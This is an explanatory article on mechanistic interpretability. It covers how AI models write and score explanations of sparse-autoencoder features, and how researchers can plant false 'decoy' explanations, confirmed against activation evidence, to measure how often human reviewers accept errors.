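# Constructing decoy explanations that resemble genuine errors in AI interpretability

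## What explanations of neurons, features and circuits are, and why false ones are planted

A decoy explanation is a false description of some part of an AI model that researchers place among genuine descriptions to measure how many false ones a reviewer accepts. The descriptions come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that tries to work out what each part of a neural network's internal computation contributes. Modern networks have too many parts for people to describe by hand, so AI models write most of the descriptions, other AI models grade them, and people check a small share.

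### Neurons, features and circuits

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into long lists of numbers as it passes from layer to layer. A neuron is one position in such a list, and its value for a given token is its activation. Some neurons are easy to describe. If a neuron is strongly active on the word "blue" and close to zero elsewhere, and raising or lowering its activation by hand moves the model's output towards or away from blue things, it is reasonable to call it a neuron for blue. This example comes from *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026). The survey adds that many neurons are not like this. They respond to several unrelated concepts at once (polysemanticity), and no short sentence describes them well.

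Researchers have therefore turned from neurons to features. A feature is a direction in the space of activations, a mixture of many neurons, that is meant to represent a single concept. The usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It takes a list of activations x and computes a much longer list, f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc), where ReLU sets every negative value to zero. It then reconstructs x approximately as W_dec f + b_dec. Training penalises both reconstruction error and having many nonzero entries in f, so typically under 1% of the entries are nonzero on any one input. Each entry corresponds to one feature. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual number of features in a sparse autoencoder as 16,384 to 262,144. It describes one feature that is active on "integral", "derivative" and "algebra", and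 another that is active on misspellings such as "freind", "adress" and "recieve".

Features are easier to interpret than neurons, though some are still unclear. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowd workers rated the interpretability of randomly chosen features and neurons on a scale from 0 to 100. Features averaged 52.8 and neurons 32.6.

A circuit is a set of connected components that together carry out a task. Barez and colleagues define it as part of the graph of a model's computation, in which the nodes are components or features and the edges are the flow of information between them. A well-known circuit is a pair of attention heads (parts of the model that move information from one token to another) that together detect a pattern earlier in the text and copy it. An explanation of a circuit contains more claims than an explanation of a feature because it has to describe what each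 part does and how one part affects the next.

### How a model writes an explanation and another tests it

An explanation is a short text that describes what a neuron, feature or circuit responds to or does. For example, "names of months in legal documents" would be a correct explanation of an invented feature that is active on "March" in "entered into as of the 3rd day of March 2019" and on "September" in "no later than 30 September". The feature stays at zero on "March" in a holiday diary and on "Tuesday" in a court order.

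To get such a sentence automatically, researchers run the model over a large body of text and collect activating examples, the passages on which the feature is active. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) takes, for each feature, up to ten passages with the strongest activation and five more from each quartile of the nonzero activations. Each passage consists of the token in question and up to 32 tokens before it. A second language model, the explainer, reads the passages and writes one sentence about what they have in common. The research group EleutherAI marks the active tokens to help the explainer. When "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye" are marked, for example, the explainer can easily identify them as idioms. In 2024 EleutherAI put the cost of interpreting 1.5 million features of GPT-2, a small, older language model, at $1,300 with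 an open model, compared with about $200,000 with earlier methods.

Activating examples are not always enough to explain a feature. In EleutherAI's tests, one feature was active on function words and punctuation marks with no visible pattern. The explainer could not explain it until it also received the list of tokens that the feature makes more likely as the model's next word: "her", "she", "herself". The right explanation in this case describes the feature's effect on the model's output, because a description of the text that activates it is nearly useless.

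The last step is a test by a scorer, a model that uses the explanation to predict where the feature is active. In the pipeline of *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, two language models each write explanations and each test the other's. Three procedures are common:

- **Simulation.** The scorer reads the explanation and predicts, token by token, how active the feature is on a passage, so that "names of months in legal documents" ought to produce a high number on "March" in a contract and zeros around it. The score is the correlation between predicted and real activations over all tokens.
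- **Detection.** The scorer reads the explanation and a mix of whole passages, and picks out those in which the feature should be active. Its score is usually balanced accuracy, the average of the share of activating passages it accepts and the share of other passages it turns down.
- **Fuzzing.** The scorer sees passages with some tokens marked and judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that the explanation describes. In EleutherAI's version all the passages are activating ones, with the marks on the right tokens in five out of seven and on wrong tokens in the other two.

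An explanation can do well on any of these and still be wrong, which is one reason to have a reviewer check it at the end.

### Why misses are hard to count

A reviewer decides whether an explanation fits the evidence. The goal is to measure the reviewer's miss rate, the share of false explanations they accept, but nobody can compute it in ordinary use. Nobody could look up the correct explanation of the month feature, for example, because sparse autoencoders learn their features without labels. Kim and colleagues accordingly put the lack of ground truth first among the obstacles to human oversight. If a reviewer rejects 60 explanations out of 1,000, a colleague can recheck those 60. The other 940 contain an unknown number of errors, and finding them would take a better reviewer, whose own misses would be equally unknown.

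None of the substitutes for an answer key is very good. Kim and colleagues treat agreement among several explainers as a sign of reliability, but concede that explainers may agree because they share a bias. A reviewer's verdicts could also be compared with existing labels, but these are often bad. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports a hand check of 100 explanations that had scored zero because they did not match the automatic label on file. Only 27% of these failures were real errors by the model that wrote the new explanation, while 43.5% were due to a poor label on file. Anyone using those labels as an answer key would therefore have blamed the model for many failures caused by the labels. The sample consists entirely of disagreements, so it does not give the error rate of labels in general.

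Research on automation bias suggests that even careful people can miss errors. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It is unclear how strongly this applies to interpretability researchers. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. The effect was weak or absent when domain experts did a task that resembled their own work, and stronger among crowd workers with no stake in the outcome. A researcher reviewing explanations of a model she is studying seems closer to the experts, though perhaps less so after hundreds of explanations in one afternoon.

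Researchers can solve this problem by supplying the answers themselves. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) did this in a different field, with 2,784 people who checked suggested readings of carbon emission figures from tables in company reports. The participants believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the researchers controlled them, including whether the first three of the ten were all right or all wrong. The researchers could therefore count both the wrong suggestions that people accepted and the right ones that they changed. People accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct each error they flagged. Those with a favourable attitude to AI also caught fewer errors, and bonus payments made no consistent difference. The same method can be applied to explanations of neurons and features, although these numbers don't carry over to them.

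If a reviewer accepts 10 of 50 planted decoys, the miss rate on decoys is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 11% to 33%. A reviewer who rejects every explanation would have a miss rate of 0%, so the test also needs explanations known to be correct and a count of how many of them the reviewer rejects.

Others have proposed similar exercises. *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills* (Hunter, Moulange and colleagues, 2024) recommends that organisations test whether staff can recognise mistakes in AI-generated advice, with healthcare as its example. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez) proposes judging explanations by whether they let an expert catch errors in the model under study, rather than errors in the explanation itself. The closest proposal is in *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in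 Active Inference Agents* (2026), which deals with AI-written explanations in the running of an energy grid. The paper acknowledges that much of its argument rests on the untested assumption that wrong explanations mislead operators, and suggests that a test with even ten participants looking for corrupted explanations would be informative.

Nobody seems to have planted false explanations of neurons or features to test human reviewers. Four differently worded searches of the preprint server arXiv found no such study, but they did not cover forums or the open web, where an informal attempt may exist. The published human studies use people's judgements to evaluate explanations. In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models* (2024), crowd workers looked at the ten images that most activate a neuron and rated four descriptions of it from 1 to 5. In *SAEExplainer* (2026),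 three annotators used an explanation to guess which of two similar texts activates the feature. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) did measure an error rate among its raters, which was 13%. This was possible because the images were labelled and the raters had to spot whether a concept such as "lizard" was present in a picture, which is much easier than judging whether "lizard" is what a neuron responds to. EleutherAI gave randomly drawn explanations that did not belong to the features in question to a scorer model, rather than to people, as a baseline for its scores.

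### What a decoy has to be

A miss rate on decoys is useful only if we can learn from it about genuine errors, the wrong explanations that an explainer produces without being asked for wrong ones. A decoy must therefore be false, as hard to catch as a genuine error, and detectable only by checking it against the evidence.

Making sure that a decoy is false is harder than it sounds. Someone who wants a wrong explanation for the month feature might change "names of months in legal documents" to "dates in legal documents". But months in contracts mostly occur inside dates, so the activating examples will all contain dates, and a reviewer could reasonably accept the altered version. If 10 decoys out of 50 are accidentally true, a perfect reviewer will accept those 10 and reject the other 40, so their measured miss rate will be 20% even though they made no mistakes.

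Decoys need to be about as hard to detect as genuine errors, because the experimenter uses the miss rate on decoys to estimate how many genuine errors the reviewer missed. Suppose 100 of 1,000 genuine explanations are wrong, and the reviewer rejects 60 of those and misses 40. The experimenter, who doesn't know about the 40, estimates their number as 60 × m / (1 − m), where m is the miss rate on decoys. If the decoys are exactly as hard as the genuine errors, m is 0.4 and the estimate is 40, which is correct. If they are as easy to reject as "names of fish", m might be 0.05, and the estimate falls to about 3. Decoys can also be too hard. "Names of months in legal documents, except May" is false if the feature also fires on May, but a reviewer whose twenty examples don't include May can't know that. If the test is full of such decoys, m might rise to 0.7 and the estimate to 140, which makes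 a decent reviewer look much worse than they are.

*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) documents how large giveaways can get without being noticed. It examines fuzzing items, scored by language models rather than people, that Neuronpedia, a public site for browsing features, had stored for 500 features of GPT-2. The site had cropped most activating passages so that the most active token sat exactly in the middle. A rule that ignores the explanation and answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked reaches a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the explanations reached 0.838. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the site's code. If the marks on non-activating passages are assumed to be in random positions, the rule drops to 0.880, but a rule that only counts marks still reaches 0.969. There is little sign that the language models exploited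 the middle token. However, a human reviewer with a few hundred items to get through might well notice something similar, such as every decoy being a few words longer than its neighbours, and could then reach a miss rate near zero without opening a single activating example.

These requirements are harder to satisfy together than separately because they conflict. The surest way to make a decoy hard to detect is to move it closer to the truth, but doing so also makes it more likely to be true.

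## How genuine explanations go wrong

Anyone who wants decoys to resemble genuine errors has to know what explainers get wrong. An explainer works from real activating examples, so its mistakes are usually related to the feature. A wrong description is too narrow or too broad, misses part of the pattern, or describes a pattern that isn't there. Explanations of circuits make more claims, so they can fail in more ways.

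### Too narrow or too broad

An explanation's recall is the share of activating text that it covers, and its precision is the share of the text it covers that activates the feature. For the month feature, "names of months in leases" has low recall, because the feature is also active on months in other contracts. "Names of months" has low precision, because it also covers months in holiday diaries. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) measured both for 300 neuron explanations written by GPT-4. Mean precision was 0.64 and mean recall was 0.50, so on average about a third of the text that fitted an explanation did not activate the neuron, and the explanation missed half of the text that did. GPT-4 is now an old explainer and these levels are probably out of date, but there are newer examples of both failures.

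An explanation tends to be too narrow when the explainer sees only the strongest activations. If the top ten passages for the month feature are all leases, "names of months in leases" fits everything the explainer has read. Oikarinen and colleagues suspect that this happens with image models. They compared five methods of explaining neurons, using 100 random neurons from each of two vision models. For each explanation, crowd workers marked which of 90 images showed the concept it named, and the researchers correlated these marks with the neuron's activation. Earlier studies had shown raters only the images with the highest activations, which tests recall alone. Linear Explanations had the highest average correlation, at 0.195, followed by CLIP-Dissect at 0.160. The other three methods, including both that rely on large language models, scored between 0.120 and 0.125.

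Of the five methods, only Linear Explanations tries to fit the whole range of activations. The researchers think the language-model methods did badly partly because they use only the images that activate a neuron most and produce overly specific descriptions, and partly because the quality of those descriptions varies a lot from neuron to neuron. The study didn't isolate either cause. It also concerns images, and the researchers expect these methods might do better on sparse autoencoder features, which are described more fully by their strongest examples.

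Some explanations are too broad because the explainer usually reads only passages that activate the feature, so nothing contradicts an overly wide description. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) gives the example of a feature that is active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The explanation "stop" still gets a high simulation score, because that score depends mostly on recall. *SAEExplainer* gives a more recent example from Neuronpedia, a feature labeled as responding to web development instructions. The researchers generated texts from that label, but none of them activated the feature, which responds to code in the programming language Dart.

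### Missed patterns, missed contexts and missing meanings

Explainers sometimes describe the topic of the passages and miss a word or string the passages share. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports a feature that is active on phrases such as "rather than…" and "not…" but was labelled "technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes" on Neuronpedia. Presumably many of the passages were technical, and the explainer summarised their topic. Explainers also sometimes turn a specific word into a general category. One feature in *SAEExplainer* is active on the word "Hates" in film titles, and an earlier explainer had labelled it as third-person singular verbs. This error is a good model for a decoy because "hates" is a third-person singular verb, so every activating example fits the label. A reviewer would have to notice that no other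 verb appears.

An explanation misses context when it identifies the word a feature responds to but not the context in which the word must appear. *FADE* (Puri, Jain and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature labelled "belt" that is active on the expression "under someone's belt", as in having some experience under one's belt. Missing a context generally makes an explanation too broad, so the two error types overlap. It is useful to record both, because "too broad" describes the extent of the error and "missed context" describes what the explainer left out.

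Some explanations correctly describe one meaning of a neuron or feature but omit the others. This is likely when one meaning accounts for most of the strongest activations. In an example from Puri and colleagues, the description captures a feature's main concept, but the feature also responds strongly to unrelated text. A reviewer who checks only the top examples will find nothing wrong with the description.

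Finally, a feature may have no coherent pattern and still receive a confident label, because a language model will nearly always supply an answer when asked what the passages have in common. Kim and colleagues describe an interpretability researcher who could find no concept in a feature's activating examples. The researcher then read explanations from several explainers, including "careful examination of records", went back to the examples with this idea in mind, and found several that did not match.

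### How often each kind occurs

Kim and colleagues distinguish faults in the feature from faults in the explainer because the remedies differ. A better prompt may repair an explanation that overlooks a pattern, but if the feature has no pattern, researchers have to retrain the sparse autoencoder. With their tool, DECODE, a researcher first compares pairs of similar features to see whether they divide a concept arbitrarily, then judges whether the explanations of each remaining feature fit its examples, and finally looks for the cause of each failure. Every feature ends up in one of five categories.

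Three researchers with experience in interpretability used the tool on 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9b, an open model from Google. For each feature they had 20 activating examples spread over four levels of activation strength, explanations from three language models, and three scores for each explanation. Each researcher assigned between 138 and 168 labels by hand in about two hours. Classifiers trained on these labels then sorted the other features.

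| Category | What it means | Where the fault lies | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well-Explained | The explanations capture the shared pattern | No fault | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Missed Syntax | They omit a shared surface pattern, such as a prefix | Explainer | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed Context | They omit a shared topic, domain or tone | Explainer | 731 | 243 | 590 |
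| Noisy Activation | The examples have no coherent pattern | Feature | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Incoherent Splitting | Two features divide one concept arbitrarily | Feature | 57 | 18 | 42 |

For all three experts, 45–51% of the features were labeled Well-Explained, 43–46% Noisy Activation, and only 5–9% faults of the explainer. These numbers are rough because classifiers assigned nearly all the labels. Kim and colleagues compared the labels with a reference set of 233 features using macro-F1, which combines precision and recall, averages over the categories, and equals 1 for perfect agreement. Labels assigned by hand scored 0.60 to 0.65, while those from the classifiers scored only 0.23 to 0.29. The split between Missed Syntax and Missed Context is the least reliable, because an expert's classifier sometimes had only two examples of a category to learn from.

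Noisy features dominate even without the classifiers. Among the features that the experts categorised by hand, Noisy Activation was two to four times as common as the two explainer faults together. That category may be too broad, though, because DECODE has no separate one for features with several distinct meanings. Kim and colleagues accept that these may deserve their own category.

If the proportions are roughly right, the most common genuine error is a plausible label on a feature that has no correct explanation. Altering correct explanations can't produce decoys of this kind, because these features have none. Making them requires finding incoherent features and either writing confident labels for them or using the labels explainers have already given them.

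By contrast, a reviewer who reads one explanation at a time cannot detect Incoherent Splitting. One feature in the study was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", but apparently never on "state", which had its own feature. The label "references to 'state'" was accurate for the second feature, and an expert noticed the problem only when reading the two side by side. Such pairs matter for decoys mainly because a description of one feature may also be true of the other, which is a collision.

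### Four measures and what they diagnose

FADE, by Puri and colleagues, automatically measures the mismatch between a feature and its description. It uses four metrics because an explanation can do well on one and fail on another.

Clarity measures whether the description is precise enough to produce text that activates the feature. A language model writes texts from the description, and the researchers compare how strongly the feature activates on these and on texts drawn at random from a large collection. The score is |2P − 1|, where P is the share of pairs in which the written text activates the feature more strongly than the random one. If the description is useless, P is about 0.5 and the score is near 0. Low clarity means the description is too vague or wrong. The description "belt" scores low because a model asked to write about belts will write about clothing, which does not activate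 the feature.

Responsiveness uses natural text instead. A language model rates the concept as absent, partly present or clearly present in passages from different levels of activation. The researchers discard the partly present group and apply the same formula to the other two. A low score means that passages containing the concept activate the feature no more strongly than passages without it.

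Purity, calculated from the same ratings, measures whether the feature activates strongly only on the concept. It is the average precision of passages ranked by activation, so it falls when passages without the concept rank high. When the other scores are good, low purity suggests a feature with several meanings. One feature in the paper activates strongly on "each" but also on many unrelated words, and its description has low purity and low clarity.

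Faithfulness measures how strongly a feature pushes the model's output towards the concept named in its description. The researchers scale the feature's activation up and down while the model generates text, and record how often the concept appears. The score is (R_max − R_0) / (1 − R_0), where R_0 is the share of outputs containing the concept when the feature is switched off and R_max is the largest share at any setting. If the concept appears in 10% of outputs with the feature off and in 28% at the best setting, the score is 0.2. A low score is only weak evidence of an error because low scores are normal. The averages were about 0.17 for sparse autoencoder features and 0.01 for neurons in the same model. The measure also fails for neurons that suppress a concept.

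The four scores narrow down the type of an error but don't determine it. The label "belt" is too broad but scores high on responsiveness and purity because it is close to the real concept, while another description that Puri and colleagues call too broad scores low on both. They found a pattern similar to that of "belt" in a whole cluster of sparse autoencoder features, which had low clarity but moderate to high responsiveness and purity. The descriptions of these features were near the truth but too imprecise to activate them. Average clarity for Neuronpedia's labels was 0.43 in an autoencoder with about 16,000 features and 0.29 in one with about 65,000. The researchers suggest that finer features are harder to put into words. If so, near misses will be a larger share of genuine errors in larger autoencoders, and decoys that are far from the truth will be less realistic there.

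### Why a low score is not proof of an error

Genuine errors can't be collected simply by taking the explanations with the worst scores. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* reports a hand check of 100 zero-scored outputs, which attributed 27% of the zeros to plain errors by the explainer and 43.5% to poor labels on file. Another 11% were mistakes by GPT-4.1-mini, the model that compared explanations with labels, which treated small differences in wording as failures. The remaining 18% concerned features that are active less than 0.001% of the time, so there were too few examples to characterise them. The paper counts these as explainer errors too, which brings the explainer's share to about 45%. The explainer was therefore not at fault in more than half of the zeros.

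The poor labels are also useful because an explainer wrote them in ordinary use, without being asked for an error. "Technical terms and phrases related to computational or algorithmic processes" is a genuine error by Neuronpedia's explainer, although it was discovered as a failure of a different model. Someone studying Neuronpedia's labels could collect such errors after checking each label against its activating examples.

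Explanations with high scores can also be wrong. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, the correlation between an explanation's simulation score and its combined precision and recall was −0.1. Puri and colleagues found that the top tenth of their neuron descriptions by simulation score were barely better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity. In the DECODE study, a rule that used only scores and default thresholds labelled 58% of the noisy features Well-Explained and recognised only 10% as noisy, while the experts recognised 67–87%. But the experts also accepted fewer of the explanations that the reference set counted as well explained, 55–75% against 84% for the rule. So neither scores nor a single quick human verdict is enough to decide what belongs in a collection of confirmed errors.

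### Building a reference set

A reference set is a collection of confirmed genuine errors with which to compare decoys. Building one starts with a random sample of the explanations that reviewers will face, written by the same explainer for the same kind of feature. The sample has to be fairly large. If explainer faults affect 5–9% of features, as in the DECODE study, finding 50 such faults requires checking between 570 and 1,020 explanations. If two people each spend ten minutes on every explanation, checking 600 takes 200 hours of work.

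Uneven sampling can reduce the labeling required. Oikarinen and colleagues showed crowd workers more of the informative images and used weights to correct for the imbalance. This matched the accuracy of uniform sampling with about a thirtieth of the labels. The same method can be used to choose which explanations to audit, though the saving may be much smaller. For example, one could audit a third of the low-scoring explanations and one in thirty of the others, counting each error among the others ten times as heavily. This works only if every explanation has some chance of selection. A rule that never audits high-scoring explanations would miss most of the noisy features.

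Each audit needs more evidence than the explainer had. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* describes a good evaluation to copy, although its checker is a language model. The evaluation uses up to 50 examples that activate the feature at all strengths, 50 random passages on which the feature is inactive, and up to 50 harder negatives, which are passages where the feature is inactive but a similar one is active. The harder negatives are the best protection against accepting an explanation that is too broad. None of these passages come from articles that the explainer read. Auditors should also be able to type in their own text and see whether the feature activates, as one expert in the DECODE study requested. This would quickly settle the case of "Hates".

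Auditors should study the examples and write down their own description before seeing the explanation. One expert in the DECODE study habitually read the explainers' suggestions first. For one feature the suggestion was "missing", and the expert searched for that idea, found few matches and rejected the explanation. The expert later found the pattern in phrases like "citation omitted" and reversed the verdict. The same thing happened with two other features. The two experts who began with the examples had no such reversals.

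Two people should audit each explanation without seeing its scores or each other's verdicts, then discuss the cases where they disagree. *From Input to Output* (2026) used this kind of blinding with two researchers who rated explanations of 40 features. They agreed on whether an explanation was plausible for 92.5% of the features, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.826 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect). The experts in the DECODE study had to choose among several categories and reached only 0.48 to 0.66. It seems sensible to decide whether an explanation is wrong before discussing the type of error, and to leave out cases that are still unclear after discussion.

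The record of each confirmed error should include its type and severity. Precision and recall on the audit passages give a simple measure of severity. As a label for the month feature, "dates in legal documents" would lose a little precision, while "names of fish" would have almost no precision or recall. Features without a coherent pattern need a separate mark because there is no better explanation to compare the error with.

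Errors that somebody has already noticed are a biased sample. Suppose that 100 explanations are wrong. Sixty of these errors are easy, and reviewers notice 90% of them. Forty are hard, and reviewers notice 10%. A collection of noticed errors will contain 54 easy ones and 4 hard ones, so hard errors make up 7% of the collection but 40% of all errors. Reviewers would miss about 16% of decoys that copied this mixture, but they miss 42% of the real errors. An experimenter who used the 16% to estimate how many errors reviewers had missed would get 11 instead of 42.

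Published examples have the same bias, and they are often also chosen to show a method's strengths. *SAEExplainer* presents the Dart and "Hates" features to show that its method succeeds where an older one fails, so they are likely to be unusually clear cases. They show that a type of error exists but are weak evidence of how common it is. The reference set in the DECODE study is probably skewed towards unclear cases. It consists of the 233 features that at least one expert had categorised by hand, and the tool was designed to steer experts towards ambiguous ones. A language model and one of the researchers labelled the features separately, and the researcher then decided each case after consulting the model's reasons. This took about eight hours in total, or two minutes per feature. Decoys matched to that set might well be harder to spot than the errors reviewers ordinarily meet.

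## Establishing that a decoy is false

An experimenter can confirm that a decoy is false by testing its predictions. An explanation of what a feature responds to implies that the feature is active on some passages and inactive on others, and anyone who can run the model can check this. Claims about what a feature or circuit does to the model's output need causal tests instead.

### Explanations as predictions

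The experimenter collects passages that neither the explainer nor the decoy's writer has seen, and records which of them activate the feature. A judge, who may be a person or a model, then decides which passages fit the explanation without seeing the activations. Comparing the two gives four counts. True positives (TP) fit the explanation and activate the feature, false positives (FP) fit but don't activate it, false negatives (FN) activate it but don't fit, and true negatives (TN) do neither. Four common metrics follow from these counts:

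- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- Intersection over union (IoU) = TP / (TP + FP + FN)
- Balanced accuracy = ½ [TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP)]

Suppose that 40 of 1,000 held-out passages activate the month feature. The numbers in this table are invented.

| Explanation | Passages that fit | Of these, active | Precision | Recall | IoU | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
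| "Names of months in legal documents" (true) | 42 | 36 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.95 |
| "Month names" (too broad) | 160 | 38 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| "January and February in legal documents" (too narrow) | 7 | 6 | 0.86 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.57 |

"Month names" wrongly includes 122 of the 960 inactive passages, and its IoU is less than a third of the true explanation's. But its balanced accuracy is only 0.04 lower, because the share of inactive passages correctly excluded falls only from 99% to 87%, and slightly higher recall makes up for part of that loss. "Month names" would rank above the true explanation on recall alone, and precision alone can't distinguish the narrow decoy from the true explanation.

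The problem is worse for rarer features. Doubling the breadth of a perfect explanation by adding random inactive passages lowers its IoU from 1 to 0.5, however rare the feature is. It lowers balanced accuracy by p / (2(1 − p)), where p is the share of passages that activate the feature. This drop is 0.02 if p is 4% and 0.0005 if p is 0.1%. Detection scores are usually balanced accuracies, so a high detection score is weak evidence that an explanation is not too broad.

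IoU doesn't help if the sample is unrepresentative. To save money, an experimenter might test the 40 active passages and only 40 random inactive ones. About five of the inactive passages would contain a month name, so "month names" would have an IoU of 0.84, against 0.89 for the true explanation. The gap shrinks from 0.55 to 0.05. The experimenter can correct this by counting each inactive passage 24 times, since the 40 sampled passages represent 960.

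Even a small error rate in the judge can also lower an explanation's score considerably. If the judge wrongly accepts 1% of the inactive passages as fitting, it adds about ten false positives, and the true explanation's IoU falls from 0.78 to about 0.65. If only 40 passages in 100,000 activate the feature, the same error rate adds about 1,000 false positives, and even a perfect explanation can't score above 0.04. A second judge should therefore recheck every inactive passage that the first judge accepted.

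### Which metrics detect both kinds of error

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested whether 18 metrics miss explanations that are too narrow or too broad. They represent each evaluation as two lists, one recording the neuron's activation on each input and the other recording whether the explanation's concept is present. The missing-labels test imitates an explanation that is too narrow by deleting each of the concept's positive labels with probability one half. The extra-labels test imitates one that is too broad by adding positive labels to random inputs until the concept is about twice as common.

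A good metric should give a lower score after either change. The researchers rescaled every metric to run from 0 to 1 and counted the share of neurons whose score fell by more than 0.001. A metric passed only if this share was above 90% in both tests, on real neurons from eight vision and language settings and on simulated neurons that match a concept perfectly.

Five metrics passed: IoU, F1, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and AUPRC. Results for two others were inconclusive, and the remaining eleven failed. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, always ranks explanations in the same order as IoU, because F1 = 2 IoU / (1 + IoU). AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision across all levels of recall.

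In a second experiment, the researchers used neurons whose concepts they already knew, such as those in the final layer of an image classifier. They paired each neuron with its correct concept and with incorrect ones, and measured how well each metric ranked the correct pairs above the others. The last column of the table gives the results, where 1 means perfect separation.

| Metric | Score fell in missing-labels test | Score fell in extra-labels test | Separation of correct from incorrect |
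|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | 0.88 |
| AUPRC | 95.6% | 99.5% | 0.84 |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | 0.81 |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | 0.80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 98.7% | 53.7% | 0.80 |
| Recall | 98.7% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Correlation, half top-activating and half random inputs | 87.8% | 60.3% | 0.66 |

Balanced accuracy did almost as well as IoU in the second experiment, perhaps because most of the incorrect concepts were unrelated to the neuron. It should be enough to confirm that "names of fish" is false. The choice of metric matters for decoys close to the truth, which are also the most useful ones. The last row shows that correlation, the best metric overall, fails once half the inputs come from the top activations. Many simulation scores use this kind of sample.

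The test adds labels at random, whereas the extra inputs covered by a real broad explanation are related to the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with real superclasses of each concept and got essentially the same results, so the finding should apply to decoys such as "month names".

Tests on text generated to match an explanation have the opposite weakness. If a language model writes passages about January and February in legal documents, nearly all of them will activate the month feature, and the narrow decoy will score well. The clarity score in FADE has this problem. Generated passages can show that a decoy is too broad, but showing that it is too narrow requires natural passages that activate the feature without fitting the decoy.

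### Test passages that give away the answer

A scorer can also do well for reasons unrelated to the explanation. The middle-token rule that Chen tried on Neuronpedia's fuzzing items beat the language models without using any explanation. It works because the site stored 17-token passages cut around the strongest activation, which falls on the ninth, or middle, token in 91.3% of activating examples. In Chen's reconstruction of the marks, the software nearly always marks the middle token in activating passages and almost never in the others.

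Other pipelines have similar giveaways. The current version of delphi, EleutherAI's scoring software, marks one particular position in every inactive passage but in only 4.3% of the active ones. In an older set of neuron data from OpenAI, the five most strongly activating passages always come first. Predicting activity on only those five gives a correlation of 0.227 with the real activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions from the explanations.

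A scorer that followed such cues would give a decoy and the truth similar scores. An experimenter might then discard false decoys and keep wrong explanations as true controls. The evidence that language models ignore the middle-token cue is weak, because only 16 items per scorer in Chen's study could have shown whether they used it. It is unclear whether the models used the number of marks.

A good safeguard is to score an explanation from another feature on the same passages. Chen did this for 49 GPT-2 features, using 64-token passages of natural text in which the strongest activation could fall anywhere. Jev, a commercial model, predicted the activation of each token. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.331 with the real activations with the right explanations, and 0.013 when Chen shuffled the explanations among the features. The best rule based on position alone scored 0.015.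 An open model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.194 with the right explanations and 0.019 with shuffled ones.

The shuffled score serves as a floor. A decoy that scores near it is almost certainly false, and a supposedly true explanation that scores near it shouldn't be used as a control. Several shuffled explanations are better than one, because a shuffled explanation is occasionally true of its new feature.

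Chen also reports two technical faults that could invalidate the check. Delphi selects the explainer's examples and the test passages with the same random seed, so for every feature, 10 of the 50 test passages were also among the explainer's examples. The second fault is omitting the special token that marks the beginning of a text. Activations that Chen recomputed without this token had a median correlation of 0.082 with Neuronpedia's stored values, compared with 0.978 when it was included, so a check that omits it tests explanations against the wrong activations.

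### How much scores move

Even with sound passages, a single score is weak evidence. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) measured how scores change with the text collection, the random draw of activating examples, the explainer and the wording of the explanation. They used features from two open language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. They measured reliability by the intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features, and they regard values below 0.5 as poor and above 0.75 as good. Each cell gives the value for Pythia, then Apertus.

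| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 | 0.12 / 0.11 |
| Random draw | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 | −0.01 / −0.08 |
| Explainer | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 | 0.48 / 0.29 |
| Paraphrase | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 | 0.65 / 0.85 |

A new random draw almost completely reordered the features by simulation and purity score. The draw accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores on Pythia, and for 67% and 62% of the variance in purity on the two models. Together, these pipeline choices affected every metric more than the design of the sparse autoencoder did. The instability is easy to overlook because average scores stayed fairly steady. Some of the variation between text collections may be genuine, since a feature for legal language will behave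 differently on computer code, but scores also changed between two collections of general web text.

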